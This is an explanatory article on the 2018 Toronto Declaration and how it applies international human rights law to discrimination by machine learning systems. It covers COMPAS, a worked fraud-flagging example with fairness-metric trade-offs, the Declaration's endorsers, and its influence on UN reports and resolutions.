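# The Toronto Declaration: human rights law applied to discrimination by machine learning systems

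## What is the Toronto Declaration, and why was it written?

The Toronto Declaration is a public statement about discrimination by machine learning systems, which is software that learns from data how to score, sort or decide instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Amnesty International and Access Now, a group that campaigns for digital rights, led the work on it. They launched it on 16 May 2018 in Toronto at RightsCon, Access Now's annual conference on human rights and technology. Its subtitle is *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*.

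The Toronto Declaration, which is not legally binding, argues that existing, binding international human rights law covers discrimination by machine learning as it covers any other discrimination. It therefore holds that states must prevent and remedy this discrimination now, without waiting for a statute on AI, and that companies have a responsibility to do the same.

The drafters kept the Declaration's scope narrow because a text with many contributors needed limits, according to *Human rights and AI*, a page on the Declaration's official site. They chose equality because they see it as the right underlying all the others and thought the evidence of harm was already significant. They add that machine learning systems "are designed to discriminate, in some respects". This is true in the plain sense of the word, since scoring systems are meant to sort people, so it matters a good deal how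 the law distinguishes wrongful sorting from ordinary sorting.

### Ethics principles and the drafters' answer

By the spring of 2018, companies, governments and research groups were writing ethical principles for AI. The Toronto Declaration's notes list four examples: the Asilomar AI Principles, from the non-profit Future of Life Institute; the Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence; *Ethically Aligned Design*, from an initiative of the engineers' association IEEE; and the accountability principles of FAT/ML, a research community concerned with fairness and transparency in machine learning. The Montréal Declaration (2018), for instance, has ten principles, including well-being, solidarity, equity and caution, and its first stated objective is to develop an "ethical framework" for AI.

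Sherif Elsayed-Ali, who worked on global issues at Amnesty, wrote in openDemocracy's *Human rights and artificial intelligence* that businesses and academics seemed genuinely interested in AI ethics, but that human rights rarely got more than a passing reference. He also disliked the suggestion that AI ethics should vary with culture, because software crosses borders easily and he feared that people in some places would end up with weaker protection than people in others.

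The drafters replied that ethical principles are "not universal, measurable or enforceable", whereas states developed human rights law together over decades and attached a right to a remedy. In the same account, they call ethics and human rights law complementary. Six years later, Access Now was harsher, calling the guidelines of that period "toothless" in *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance*.

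Elsayed-Ali's observation is one insider's impression, but a later count fits it fairly well. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) considers five sets of AI principles by civil society groups, three of which explicitly adopt a human rights framework. Access Now co-wrote one of those three, the Toronto Declaration, and wrote another by itself. Only one of the five sets explicitly adopts the framework without Access Now's involvement, so the approach seems unusual for its time, even among campaigners.

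### The example the drafters cited

Anna Bacciarelli, Amnesty's adviser on technology and human rights and one of the drafters, said at the launch that there were many examples of discriminatory systems. According to ITBusiness.ca's *Machine learning systems that discriminate violate human rights, Toronto-based declaration says*, the example she gave came from a 2016 investigation by the American newsroom ProPublica. The Declaration's notes also cite the investigation, alongside its advice to states to "act cautiously" with machine learning in the justice system.

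ProPublica's *Machine Bias* examined COMPAS, a score that Northpointe sold to American courts and prison authorities to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. The reporters looked at people arrested during 2013 and 2014 in Broward County, Florida. They obtained the scores of over 7,000 of them and looked up who faced new charges within two years. COMPAS was wrong about Black and white defendants at roughly the same rate, but it more often overestimated the risk for Black defendants and underestimated it for white defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 47.7% of white defendants lower risk, compared with 28.0% of Black defendants. After the reporters controlled for criminal history, recidivism, age and gender, Black defendants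 were still 45% more likely to be scored as higher risk for committing any new crime.

None of the 137 questions behind the score asks about race. Some ask whether a parent ever went to prison, or how many friends use illegal drugs. Tim Brennan, who co-founded Northpointe, told ProPublica that it is hard to build such a score without items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them out reduces accuracy. The company kept the exact calculation secret. In Wisconsin, a judge who had seen Paul Zilly's scores threw out a plea deal in which the prosecutor recommended a year in county jail, and sent him to state prison for two years. The judge later cut the sentence to 18 months, and said he would probably have given that sentence originally if he hadn't had the score.

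Northpointe rejected the analysis, and Criminal Justice Datasheets, a catalogue of research data, notes that follow-up research challenged the conclusion that COMPAS is racially biased. ProPublica's own figures allow for that argument, because the two groups have about the same overall error rate, even though one has nearly twice the rate of false alarms. The report would therefore be weak evidence that COMPAS broke the law, but it was a good illustration for the drafters because it showed a large racial gap in the errors of a system that includes no question about race.

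### Drafting, launch and revision

Five policy specialists wrote the original document: Bacciarelli and Joe Westby of Amnesty, and Fanny Hidvégi, Estelle Massé and Drew Mitnick of Access Now. A seven-member steering committee, including the Cornell researcher Solon Barocas and Frederike Kaltheuner of Privacy International, helped set its scope. On 15 May 2018, the day before the launch, Amnesty and Access Now chaired a one-day meeting at the Toronto offices of the company Element AI.

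The Toronto Declaration's *Authors* page names 32 people who attended. Most came from campaign groups and universities, but others included Norberto Andrade of Facebook, Tim Engelhardt of the UN Human Rights Office, and Maroussia Levesque of Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry. John Havens, who ran the IEEE initiative whose principles the Declaration cites, also attended, which suggests that the ethics and human rights camps were less separate than the drafters' argument implies. The participants discussed the main points and edited sections together, but their attendance did not commit their employers to the result.

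According to Access Now (2018), the experts were still "live-drafting" the Declaration on the 15th, and it was launched at noon the next day. ITBusiness.ca reported on the day of the launch that a final version would appear at the end of the month.

The text was later revised, and the two organisations now publish the revised version as the Declaration. It has 59 paragraphs, compared with 56 in the launch text, and the wording differs in many places. Its exact date is hard to establish because it carries only the launch date, and none of the posts that Access Now files under the Declaration's name announces a new version. Human Rights Watch's *Toronto Declaration* (2018), from July, even describes the text as final on 16 May.

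The text was probably revised between late May and December 2018. On 23 May, Enrique Piracés, who had been at the drafting meeting, and his colleague Jay Aronson still quoted the original preamble in *CHRS Endorses the "Toronto Declaration" on Equality and Non-Discrimination* (2018). The same wording appears on Access Now's launch-day page, *The Toronto Declaration* (2018). The document number on Amnesty International's copy of the revised text, also titled *The Toronto Declaration*, ends in 2018.

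### Whom human rights law binds

International human rights law consists mainly of treaties. Two are especially relevant here, and a committee of experts supervises each. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has the Human Rights Committee, while the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights has the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (CESCR). Both committees publish "general comments" that explain how they interpret their treaties. The Toronto Declaration calls this body of law "universal" and "binding", which is a slight overstatement because each treaty binds only the states that join it and general comments are interpretations.

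A state that has joined a treaty must respect, protect and fulfil the rights in it. For discrimination, this means that the state must not discriminate, must stop others from doing so, and must take active steps towards equality. Article 26 of the first Covenant is especially important here. The Human Rights Committee reads it as a right in itself that forbids discrimination in any field that public authorities regulate, including fields the Covenant never mentions, such as social security. In *Oulajin and Kaiss v. The Netherlands* (1992), the Committee held that a state need not have social security laws, but that if it passes them, any distinctions between claimants must rest on reasonable and objective criteria. The same reasoning would apply to a benefits office that ranks claims with a machine learning system, because the rule covers how the state treats people, whatever tool it uses.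 The Declaration's legal case rests on this principle, which is hard to fault.

Companies do not join treaties, so the law applies to them through the state. CESCR's *General comment No. 20* (2009) requires states to adopt measures, including legislation, so that private landlords, lenders and others do not discriminate. The Declaration draws on the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) for what companies owe directly. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed these 31 principles that June. They cover the state's duty to protect human rights, the company's responsibility to respect them, and access to a remedy.

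By its own terms, the United Nations text creates no new obligations in international law. A company's responsibility to respect human rights is a "global standard of expected conduct", which applies whether or not the local government meets its own human rights obligations. This responsibility is separate from legal liability, which national law largely determines. To meet it, a company should carry out human rights due diligence, which means assessing its actual and possible harms, acting on the findings, tracking whether the action worked, and reporting on it.

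When a government agency buys a risk score from a private firm, the state keeps its treaty obligation even though it has contracted out the service. The firm has a responsibility, but national law determines whether anyone can take it to court. Access Now's press release blurred this difference when it presented the Declaration as offering a global ethics framework "that is legally binding". That description is accurate for states, but it is accurate for companies only where a national legislature has made the framework binding on them.

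### What counts as discrimination

Paragraph 13 of the Toronto Declaration copies its definition of discrimination from the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 18* (1989). Discrimination is a distinction, exclusion, restriction or preference that is based on a ground such as race, sex, religion, political opinion, property or "other status" and has the "purpose or effect" of destroying or weakening people's equal enjoyment of their rights. The Declaration presents this as the definition "under international law" but leaves out how the Committee derived it. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does not define discrimination, as the Committee pointed out, so the Committee built a definition from two narrower treaties, on racial discrimination and on discrimination against women.

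"Purpose or effect" means that either is enough for discrimination. A housing office that sets out to keep a minority away has a discriminatory purpose, but it may also produce that effect without intending to, for instance by training a model on decades of biased decisions. Intent is seldom the issue with machine learning, so most cases fall under "effect".

CESCR distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is treating a person less favourably than someone in a similar situation for a reason related to a prohibited ground, as when a school hires teachers by their politics. Indirect discrimination comes from a rule that looks neutral but disproportionately affects a protected group. For example, a school that requires a birth certificate for enrolment may shut out ethnic minorities or non-nationals who have none. If COMPAS discriminates, the discrimination would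 be indirect, since its questionnaire has no question about race. The 1989 definition, which the Declaration copies, covers distinctions "based on" a ground, while CESCR's 2009 definition covers those "directly or indirectly" based on one. The 2009 definition therefore supports a claim of indirect discrimination more plainly. Under paragraph 45 of the Declaration, however, companies should also look for indirect discrimination.

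A disparity does not by itself prove discrimination. Under the last paragraph of the UN Human Rights Committee's 1989 comment, different treatment is not discrimination if the criteria are reasonable and objective and the aim is legitimate under the Covenant. CESCR applies a similar test but also requires the measure and its effects to be proportionate to the aim. The Committee also allows a state to give a disadvantaged group preferential treatment for a time to correct discrimination, which seems to leave room for a public body to adjust a model in that group's favour.

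The Declaration does not restate the justification test. Its notes cite paragraphs 7 and 12 of the first comment and paragraphs 11 and 36 of the second, but the test is in paragraph 13 of both. This is a real gap for systems designed to distinguish between people. CESCR counts income as a form of property, and property is one of the listed grounds, so a reader with only the Declaration's definition might conclude that every mortgage model that weighs income discriminates. Under the full test, the lender has to show that income is a reasonable and objective criterion and that the model's effects are proportionate to its aim.

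It is unclear how much guidance the test gives. In *Implicit taxonomy of the equality jurisprudence of the UN Human Rights Committee* (2021), Niels Petersen reviewed the Committee's decisions on individual complaints about equality and found its doctrines inconsistently applied and too vague to help resolve cases. A court that applied the test to COMPAS would probably accept public safety as a legitimate aim. It would then have to decide whether the criteria were reasonable and whether the false alarms were disproportionate. To judge the criteria, it would need the calculation that Northpointe declined to publish.

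## What does it ask of states and companies?

Much of the Toronto Declaration would make that kind of information public before a dispute reached court. It sets out obligations for states (paragraphs 22–41), responsibilities for companies (42–51) and rules on remedy that cover both (52–56).

Suppose a benefits agency buys a machine learning system that flags claims for fraud checks. The supplier trained it on the agency's fraud records. Of the 10,000 claimants, 2,000 belong to group A, an ethnic minority, and 8,000 to group B.

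| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Recorded frauds | 200 (10%) | 400 (5%) |
| Claims flagged | 200 | 400 |
| Flags that were right | 100 (50%) | 200 (50%) |
| Innocent claimants flagged | 100 of 1,800 (5.6%) | 200 of 7,600 (2.6%) |

Half the flags in each group are correct, but an innocent person in group A is about twice as likely to be flagged as an innocent person in group B.

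### What the agency must do

The agency is part of the state, so the stricter rules apply to it. States must not discriminate through machine learning, whether alone or with a private partner (22, 25), and must "refrain altogether" from using tools that lead to discriminatory outcomes (29). They must also follow existing law, such as data protection law (23), and update their safeguards for the new technology (26).

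Under paragraph 31 of the Toronto Declaration, the agency must investigate the model for discrimination before using it and for as long as it runs, and also before buying it where possible. The suggested methods include impact assessments, trials before release, independent expert review and audits of the live system. Affected groups should take part "with decision-making power", which goes well beyond consultation. For example, claimants from A might help decide whether a flag can delay a payment.

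Paragraph 31 requires the agency to investigate but leaves the methods optional, because the list of methods opens with "This may include". An agency that ran a single bias test could argue that it had complied. Any serious investigation would produce something like the table above, but the paragraph does not require it.

Paragraph 32 covers transparency. The agency should announce that it uses the model, explain in accessible terms how the model reaches its results, and document what it has done about discrimination. It should choose a system that outsiders can audit and avoid "black box" systems, which nobody can hold to meaningful standards of accountability. In high-risk contexts, it should not use black box systems at all. The Declaration does not define "high-risk", but paragraph 27 lists welfare benefits among the areas where the risk may be high. On that reading, the agency could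 not buy from a supplier that kept its calculation secret from everyone, as Northpointe did with COMPAS. If the agency worried that a full explanation would teach people how to avoid a flag, it could probably keep some details from the public as long as an independent auditor saw them, because the standard is "maximum possible transparency".

Officials need training in human rights and data analysis, and the agency needs diverse staff and independent oversight, including by judges when necessary (33). Decisions must also meet due process standards, which here would mean telling claimants what they are suspected of and hearing their response before stopping any payments.

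The state keeps its obligations when it uses a contractor (34), so the agency should retain control over how it uses the model and require the supplier to carry out human rights due diligence and report on it publicly (35). This may be the most practical clause in the Declaration, because a public buyer can use it to make a company's non-binding responsibility a binding contract term.

The remaining obligations fall on the wider state. It must act to eliminate discrimination (36), and it should widen access to science and engineering and fund research on preventing harm (37). It must also protect people from discrimination by companies (24, 38–39). If a bank bought the same model to screen loan applicants, the state should already have rules for that use (40).

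### What the supplier should do

Under the Toronto Declaration, companies that develop or deploy machine learning should meet their responsibility to respect human rights through due diligence (42–43), which consists of identification, prevention and transparency (44).

The supplier should assess the risk during development and deployment (45). It should look for known causes such as unrepresentative data or data that reflect historic bias, and consult affected groups and independent experts (46). In this case, before training a model, it should ask why A's recorded fraud rate is double B's. It then has to correct for discrimination in the data, the design and the effects of the model, build a diverse team, and submit the system to an outside audit if the risk is significant (47). After the sale it should keep monitoring the model for discriminatory effects and correct its errors (49).

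Transparency (50–51) means that the supplier discloses the risks it found, any specific instances of discrimination, and what it did about them. If there is a risk of discrimination, the supplier may also have to publish a technical specification with samples of the training data. Benefit claims contain details of people's health and income, and the Declaration does not explain how to publish samples of them while protecting privacy. Finally, there should be a way to tell people that the model discriminated against them and how they can challenge the result.

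### What a wrongly flagged claimant should get

Victims must have prompt and effective remedies (52), and the means of obtaining them must exist before deployment (17). The supplier should help provide a clear, independent complaints process, with named roles and a route to appeal and judicial review (53). The state must guarantee access to a remedy (41) and should settle who is legally responsible for a decision made with the model (56c), so that the agency and the supplier cannot blame each other. The Declaration also warns that a discriminatory tool in the justice system would compromise the institution that is supposed to provide the remedy (55, 56b).

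A claimant in A sees only one letter, not the 5.6% and 2.6% figures. The Toronto Declaration recognises this difficulty (54) but does not specify who must prove what. CESCR says the burden of proof should rest on the authority when only it knows the relevant facts. That rule would help the claimant more than most of the transparency provisions would.

Repairing the harm is also difficult. If the model had flagged innocent people in A at B's rate, it would have flagged about 47 instead of 100, but nobody can say which 53 were flagged because of the disparity. Compensation is better suited to cases where the victims can be identified, so the more useful remedy here is probably a guarantee of non-repetition, which both CESCR and paragraph 56d include. In practice, that means changing the model or how the agency uses it.

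### How the revision changed the duties

Three changes between the text that Amnesty and Access Now launched and the revised text affect how much the Declaration demands.

Under the launch text of the Toronto Declaration, a company that judged the risk of discrimination too high or impossible to mitigate "should consider not deploying" the system. Under paragraph 48 of the current text, the company "should not deploy" it in that context. The new wording is stricter, because a supplier could comply with the old wording by considering whether to withhold the system and then selling it. The company still assesses the risk itself, and no paragraph defines "too high".

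The launch text also called on states to create penalties and sanctions for bodies that caused discriminatory outcomes after failing to take appropriate action. Paragraph 56d now calls for effective remedies for victims, including reparation that can involve compensation, sanctions and guarantees of non-repetition. This is better for claimants, who no longer depend on a finding that the body failed to act, but it is a weaker deterrent because sanctions are now one option, to be used "where appropriate".

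The revision weakened the closing call, which used to urge states and companies to avoid discrimination and now, in paragraph 57, urges them to avoid it "where possible". This is hard to reconcile with the word "altogether", which the same revision added to paragraph 29. It is also hard to reconcile with the law, since CESCR treats non-discrimination as an immediate obligation and accepts a lack of resources as an excuse only if the state has made every effort. The phrase may only acknowledge that some discrimination will occur despite efforts to prevent it, because the next sentence requires remedies when it does. The launch text made a similar concession in its paragraph on public services, which the revision removed. A conclusion cannot reduce a treaty obligation, but an agency's lawyer would still quote the phrase in the agency's defence.

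In a smaller change, paragraph 37 now states that diversity programmes in science and engineering are not "ends in themselves", whereas the Access Now launch text said they were.

### How past checks can distort the records

Everything in the table depends on recorded fraud, and an agency records fraud only where it looks. Suppose it had checked everyone in A and a random half of B, and counted everyone else as honest. A true fraud rate of 10% in both groups would then produce the records above, with 200 frauds in A and 400 of the real 800 in B. The error rates would also be wrong, because B's 7,600 "innocent" claimants would include 400 undetected frauds.

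The problem can also sustain itself. If the agency now checks only the claims that the model flags, it will find 100 frauds in A (5% of claimants) and 200 in B (2.5%). A's recorded rate is again double B's. This would happen whatever the true rates were, as long as half the flags in each group were right. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, describes the same loop in policing, where extra patrols in a neighbourhood with average crime levels record more crime, which leads police to send more patrols.

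*How to be fair?* (2024) gives a real example of this risk. The Dutch tax administration used a system to choose which child benefit recipients to audit, and the paper presents it as a case of selection bias, in which the data do not represent the population. In experiments on fraud detection, *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) found that when false labels inflated one group's fraud rate, false positives were also skewed against that group.

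Checking one group more heavily can bias a model for or against that group. According to *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019), the inspectors' bias carries over if the model learns to copy the human decision to check someone, or if the developer counts unchecked people as negatives. Otherwise it can reverse. For example, suppose inspectors suspected A on weaker evidence, checked 1,000 people in each group, and found 200 frauds in A and 400 in B. Those frauds make up 10% of all claimants in A and 5% in B, but 20% and 40% of the people checked. A model trained only on the people checked would treat A as the safer group.

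The Toronto Declaration anticipates this kind of problem. Paragraph 31c tells states to examine "markers of success" for bias and self-fulfilling loops, and paragraph 49 also warns companies about such loops. The agency could comply by checking a small random sample of claims from each group every year, which would give it a fraud rate that did not depend on the model or on past suspicion.

### No measure and no threshold

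The main practical objection to the Toronto Declaration is that it tells people to prevent discrimination without naming a measure of fairness or a threshold. The agency would face this problem even with perfect records. If the engineer tests precision (the share of flags that are right), the model passes, with 50% in each group. It also passes on the miss rate (the share of recorded frauds it fails to flag), which is also 50% in each group. But it fails on the false-positive rate (the share of innocent people it flags).

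This conflict is not peculiar to the invented numbers. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a study of scores like COMPAS, that when two groups have different base rates (here, rates of recorded fraud), a score with equal precision must have unequal false-positive rates or unequal miss rates. The reason is an identity, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes is true of any classifier:

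false-positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − miss rate)

With precision at 50%, the middle term is 1. The first term is 200/1,800 for A and 400/7,600 for B, and halving each gives 5.6% for A and 2.6% for B. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that when base rates differ, two groups can have equal precision and equal miss rates only if their false positive rates differ. The exception is a perfect model.

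The engineer can close the gap, but every way of doing so opens another:

- **Flag fewer people in A.** With precision still at 50%, the model would flag about 95 people in A and miss 76% of the recorded fraud there, against 50% in B.
- **Flag more people in B.** If the model caught no extra fraud, it would have to flag about 222 more innocent people in B. Precision there would fall to 32%, and nobody in A would be better off.
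- **Improve the model for A.** It would need to catch the same 100 frauds with only 47 false alarms. This is the best outcome, but the data may not allow it, and precision would then be 68% in A and 50% in B.

A separate cut-off score for each group could equalise the error rates, but it would treat two people with the same score differently because of their ethnicity. That looks like direct discrimination, unless it qualifies as the temporary preferential treatment that the UN Human Rights Committee allows.

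Another option is to flag the same share of each group, which here would be 6%, or 120 people in A and 480 in B. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) notes that many legal and professional frameworks use this measure because it does not require knowing who committed fraud. The paper also shows that when base rates differ, the measure conflicts with equal error rates unless the model guesses at random, and it advises checking the base rates before relying on the measure.

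The mathematics is less restrictive if "equal" can mean "nearly equal". Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023) found in *The Possibility of Fairness* that, with a small margin of error, many models satisfy all three measures even when base rates differ moderately. This weakens the claim that fairness is impossible, but somebody still has to choose the margin. The gap in the example is 2.9 percentage points, so the model passes with a three-point margin, but it fails badly if the test is a ratio, because A's rate is 2.1 times B's.

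### What the law offers in place of a number

A human rights lawyer would reply that the missing threshold is deliberate, because whether a disparity is legally justified depends on its context. Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, so the dispute would mostly be about proportionality, which depends heavily on what happens after a flag. The same table could therefore be acceptable in one agency and unlawful in another. If an official only reviews the file, 100 false alarms in A may be tolerable, but they probably are not if the agency stops the rent money for two months. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly suggests that equal miss rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false-positive rates for detention.

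This reply is legally sound. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026), in which lawyers and engineers studied hiring systems, explains that a court may find discrimination in a system that passes a fairness metric, and may also accept a disadvantage that is objectively justified.

The Declaration gives engineers no test to run before launch. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, reviewed European Union case law, which is separate from the UN treaties but uses a similar justification test. They found that courts rarely set a threshold for disparity and do not compare groups consistently. In *Seymour-Smith*, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a rule on length of employment, and the Court of Justice thought the difference too small to show indirect discrimination. In *Gerster*, it looked only at the people disadvantaged by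 a promotion rule, 87% of whom were women, and found the rule discriminatory unless the employer could justify it.

The agency's lawyer would follow *Seymour-Smith* and point out that 90% of A and 95% of B avoid a flag, a smaller gap than in that case. The claimant's lawyer would answer that the model flags 10% of A and 5% of B. Both descriptions are accurate, and neither uses the false-positive rate. Zuiderveen Borgesius thinks that non-discrimination law barely addresses incorrect predictions, so the false-positive rate may not decide the case, even though it worries the engineer most.

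Wachter and colleagues think the flexibility is intentional and valuable, but warn that it lets developers choose whichever metric makes their system look best. They propose a standard statistic, conditional demographic disparity, as evidence for a judge to interpret. Among people who are alike in some relevant respect, it compares a group's share of those disadvantaged with its share of everyone else. Across all claimants, group A makes up 33% of those flagged and 19% of the rest. To compare similar claimants, the agency would repeat the calculation within each type of benefit, for example.

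The objection is only partly right. The Toronto Declaration was right not to set a universal threshold, because that would have misstated the law. But it could have asked agencies to publish their error rates by group and to defend the measure they chose, and it asks for neither.

### Data on the groups themselves

The agency can calculate these figures only if it knows who belongs to A. CESCR expects states to monitor equality with indicators broken down by protected ground, and normally to let people identify their own group. For some groups, though, being on a government list is dangerous. Paragraph 19 of the Toronto Declaration recognises that data can help to reduce discrimination and that collecting them poses particular difficulty for some groups, and it calls for additional protections, including for sensitive data. It does not explain how to measure discrimination against people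 when recording their group would put them at risk.

European law shows how hard this is. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits using data on ethnicity, religion or health, with exceptions. The EU's AI Act permits using such data to detect bias while a developer trains and tests a high-risk system, but He and colleagues find no equivalent permission for monitoring the system once it is in use. In hiring, that leaves consent, which is rarely given freely when the employer asks for it. A benefits agency might find another basis in national law, but if it asked for consent, its claimants would have at least as much reason to feel pressured.

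Their solution is for an independent third party to ask people for the data, and only after they have received their results. The third party and the company then use multi-party computation, a cryptographic method, to calculate the rates for each group without seeing each other's data. They tested it on a European job platform with more than 10 million candidates. But participation has to be voluntary, and they warn that low trust can leave the samples small and biased. If one in ten of the wrongly flagged people in A agreed to take part, the agency would be estimating its false-positive rate from ten people.

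## Who endorsed it, and what influence has it had?

Most of the duties in the Toronto Declaration fall on states and companies. At its launch, Access Now invited any "organisation, company or government" to endorse it. In April 2024, the official list of endorsers included no states or companies, and its heading for the tech sector had nothing under it.

| Type of endorser | On the list | Of these, at the drafting meeting |
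|---|---|---|
| Civil society, including Amnesty and Access Now | 24 | 8 |
| Academic centres | 3 | 1 |
| Tech sector | 0 | 0 |
| Individuals | 6 | 3 |

Civil society groups that endorsed the declaration include Human Rights Watch, Article 19, AlgorithmWatch and organizations from Nigeria, Pakistan and Australia. The endorser closest to a technology company is the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The list also includes one embassy, that of Užupis, a district of Vilnius that artists declared a republic as a joke.

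The Toronto Declaration has 31 endorsers besides its two authors. Ten of them, about a third, had worked on the text by attending the drafting meeting or sending someone to it. The declaration's record of the meeting also lists people from Facebook, Element AI, the UN Human Rights Office and Canada's foreign ministry. None of the four is on the list of endorsers, but that doesn't show that they disagreed with the result. Privacy International is missing too, although one of its staff sat on the steering committee.

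Companies or governments may have endorsed the Toronto Declaration since 2024, but it seems unlikely. In August 2026 its homepage still described the endorsers as "many civil society and research groups", and it would probably have mentioned a government's signature.

### Hopes and doubts at the launch

Supporters had hoped for endorsements from beyond campaign groups, and told ITBusiness.ca that the United Nations could adopt the Declaration. The site's reporter expected it to lead to guidelines for developers and data scientists. Such guidelines could have filled gaps in the Declaration, such as how to choose between precision and equal false-positive rates.

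Steve Crown, a vice president and deputy general counsel at Microsoft, called the Declaration a "hugely important step". He added that Microsoft did not want "pre-emptive regulation" before people understood how to use the legal tools they already had. The two remarks are partly compatible, since a company can easily agree that existing law already covers machine learning while wanting to delay new regulation. But the Declaration also asks states to regulate private uses of machine learning and settle who is liable for its decisions, which is harder to reconcile with Crown's wish to wait. Microsoft is not on the 2024 list, perhaps partly for this reason.

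Dinah PoKempner, then general counsel of Human Rights Watch, thought the drafters had reached consensus largely because they took so much of the language from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. "It's not as though we just invented something," she told a session at RightsCon. The borrowed language helps the Declaration's legal argument but makes its influence hard to trace. A government that demands equality and effective remedies in AI may have got the idea from the Declaration or from the treaties the drafters copied. A citation is better evidence, though even that may show only that an author found the text useful for a point already made.

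### A UN expert's use of the Declaration

In June 2020, the UN Human Rights Council received a report that cites the Declaration twice, *Racial discrimination and emerging digital technologies* (Achiume, 2020). E. Tendayi Achiume wrote it as special rapporteur on racism, an independent expert whom the Council appoints to investigate and advise.

Achiume first cites the Declaration in relation to the debate over ethics and human rights. She tells states to ground ethical frameworks for AI in binding human rights law, and offers the Declaration as an example of the "symbiotic relationship" that should exist between them. This is close to the drafters' view that the two are complementary. She also credits the Declaration with "actionable guidelines", which is rather generous because it leaves the choice of methods open.

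In her second citation of the Declaration, Achiume adopts its three steps of corporate due diligence. She presents them alongside the UN Guiding Principles, so she is using the Declaration to apply an existing standard to machine learning.

She cites other models for her more demanding recommendations. She wants public authorities to complete an equality impact assessment before they adopt a system, and praises a Council of Europe recommendation of April 2020 as a move in that direction. She also wants them to use only auditable systems, and cites Canadian reforms as a first step. Her example of an outright ban is San Francisco's ban on the city government's use of facial recognition. The Declaration makes similar demands on assessment and auditing, but she does not credit it with them.

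One other passage in Achiume's report may draw on the Declaration. She argues that affected minority communities must have "decision-making roles", and paragraph 31 of the Declaration calls for their participation "with decision-making power". This demand is unusual enough to suggest that she borrowed it from the Declaration, which she had clearly read. But she does not cite the Declaration there, and the idea in both texts could have come from the same campaigners.

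Achiume is stricter on companies than the Declaration. She thinks relying on them to regulate themselves is "a mistake", because their duties to shareholders will tend to prevail when the stakes are high. She also thinks they may cite human rights mainly for good publicity. She therefore wants due diligence to include legally binding obligations.

### Discrimination across several systems

Achiume's largest addition is her account of structural discrimination. She uses the term for cases where several technologies and institutions together deny a group its rights across much of life, whether or not anyone intends it.

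One of her examples is the Gangs Violence Matrix, a British police database of suspected gang members. Black people made up 78% of those listed but, by the police's own figures, only 27% of those responsible for serious youth violence. The police also shared the database with job centres, housing associations and schools. A housing association or college that turned away everyone on it would exclude mostly Black people without using race as a criterion. A young man wrongly listed could then lose both a home and a college place because of one police record.

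An audit of a single model could easily miss this. The benefits agency in the earlier example might equalise its error rates and still refer flagged claimants to a landlord or the police. Most of the Declaration's practical duties concern one system at a time, so Achiume's approach is a useful correction, although it is harder to apply. She does not explain how a court should divide responsibility among a police force, a landlord and a college that each contributed part of the harm.

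Her example from Australia is closer to that of the benefits agency. An automated system called robo-debt looked for people whom the state had overpaid and sent them letters asking for documents. It sent about 20,000 letters a week for six months in 2016 and 2017. An investigation estimated that 20% to 40% were false positives, which would be about 100,000 to 200,000 letters. Indigenous Australians receive benefits at higher rates than white Australians, so Achiume concludes that they were harmed most, and they also faced more barriers to challenging a debt.

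### Proof, and a decision against Facebook

The Australian government made recipients prove that they owed nothing. This is almost the reverse of CESCR's rule on the burden of proof. Achiume describes the same imbalance in discrimination claims generally. Contracts and intellectual property law can keep the code and data secret, and sometimes even the programmers cannot explain a result. The victim still has to meet a heavy burden of proof, while the company has few if any legal duties to show that its system does not discriminate.

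Achiume recommends impact assessments, auditable systems and statistics broken down by race or ethnicity, but she does not recommend moving that burden. She goes further than paragraph 19 of the Declaration on statistics, arguing that European Union countries that prohibit collecting them are preventing themselves from meeting their obligations and should change their laws. Her report also describes how China collects DNA samples and iris scans from Uighurs and tracks their movements, which shows why some minorities would be wary. She answers that people should identify their own group, and that privacy and participation should be conditions of any collection. That seems right in principle, but it works only if the minority trusts the state.

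Outsiders can sometimes produce the evidence themselves. Achiume recounts how Facebook used to let advertisers exclude users with certain "ethnic affinities", which could keep Black people from seeing housing advertisements. In a less obvious case, the campaign group Global Witness ran experiments in which it placed job advertisements without choosing an audience by sex, and Facebook's system showed some mostly to women and others mostly to men. After these experiments, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body, found in February 2025 that Meta, Facebook's owner, had discriminated on the ground of sex.

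The Institute's decisions are not legally binding, so the finding carries authority but does not by itself force Meta to change the system. It supports the Declaration's thesis that existing equality law can apply to an algorithm. It is not evidence of the Declaration's influence, because the Institute applies Dutch equal treatment law, which would have covered the complaint without the Declaration.

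### The Human Rights Council's 2026 resolution

The Human Rights Council, whose 47 members are states, has moved more slowly than its expert. In a 2023 resolution on new technologies, it called for "adequate explainability" in decisions supported by AI, and for AI systems to use data in line with human rights law. The Council adopted the resolution by consensus, although China and India disassociated themselves from it, according to the news site SpaceDaily.

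On 6 October 2026 the Council adopted Resolution 63/15, its first detailed resolution devoted only to AI and human rights. Thirteen states from four of the UN's regions sponsored it, and it passed without a vote. Yuval Shany, a professor and fellow at Oxford, summarises the resolution in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*.

Much of the preamble resembles the Declaration. The preamble calls for human rights due diligence and impact assessments, and it supports transparency, human oversight and access to effective remedies. It treats non-discrimination as one of the rights at risk, along with privacy, free expression and participation in public affairs. It also covers subjects outside the Declaration's scope, including the environment and languages with little digital material.

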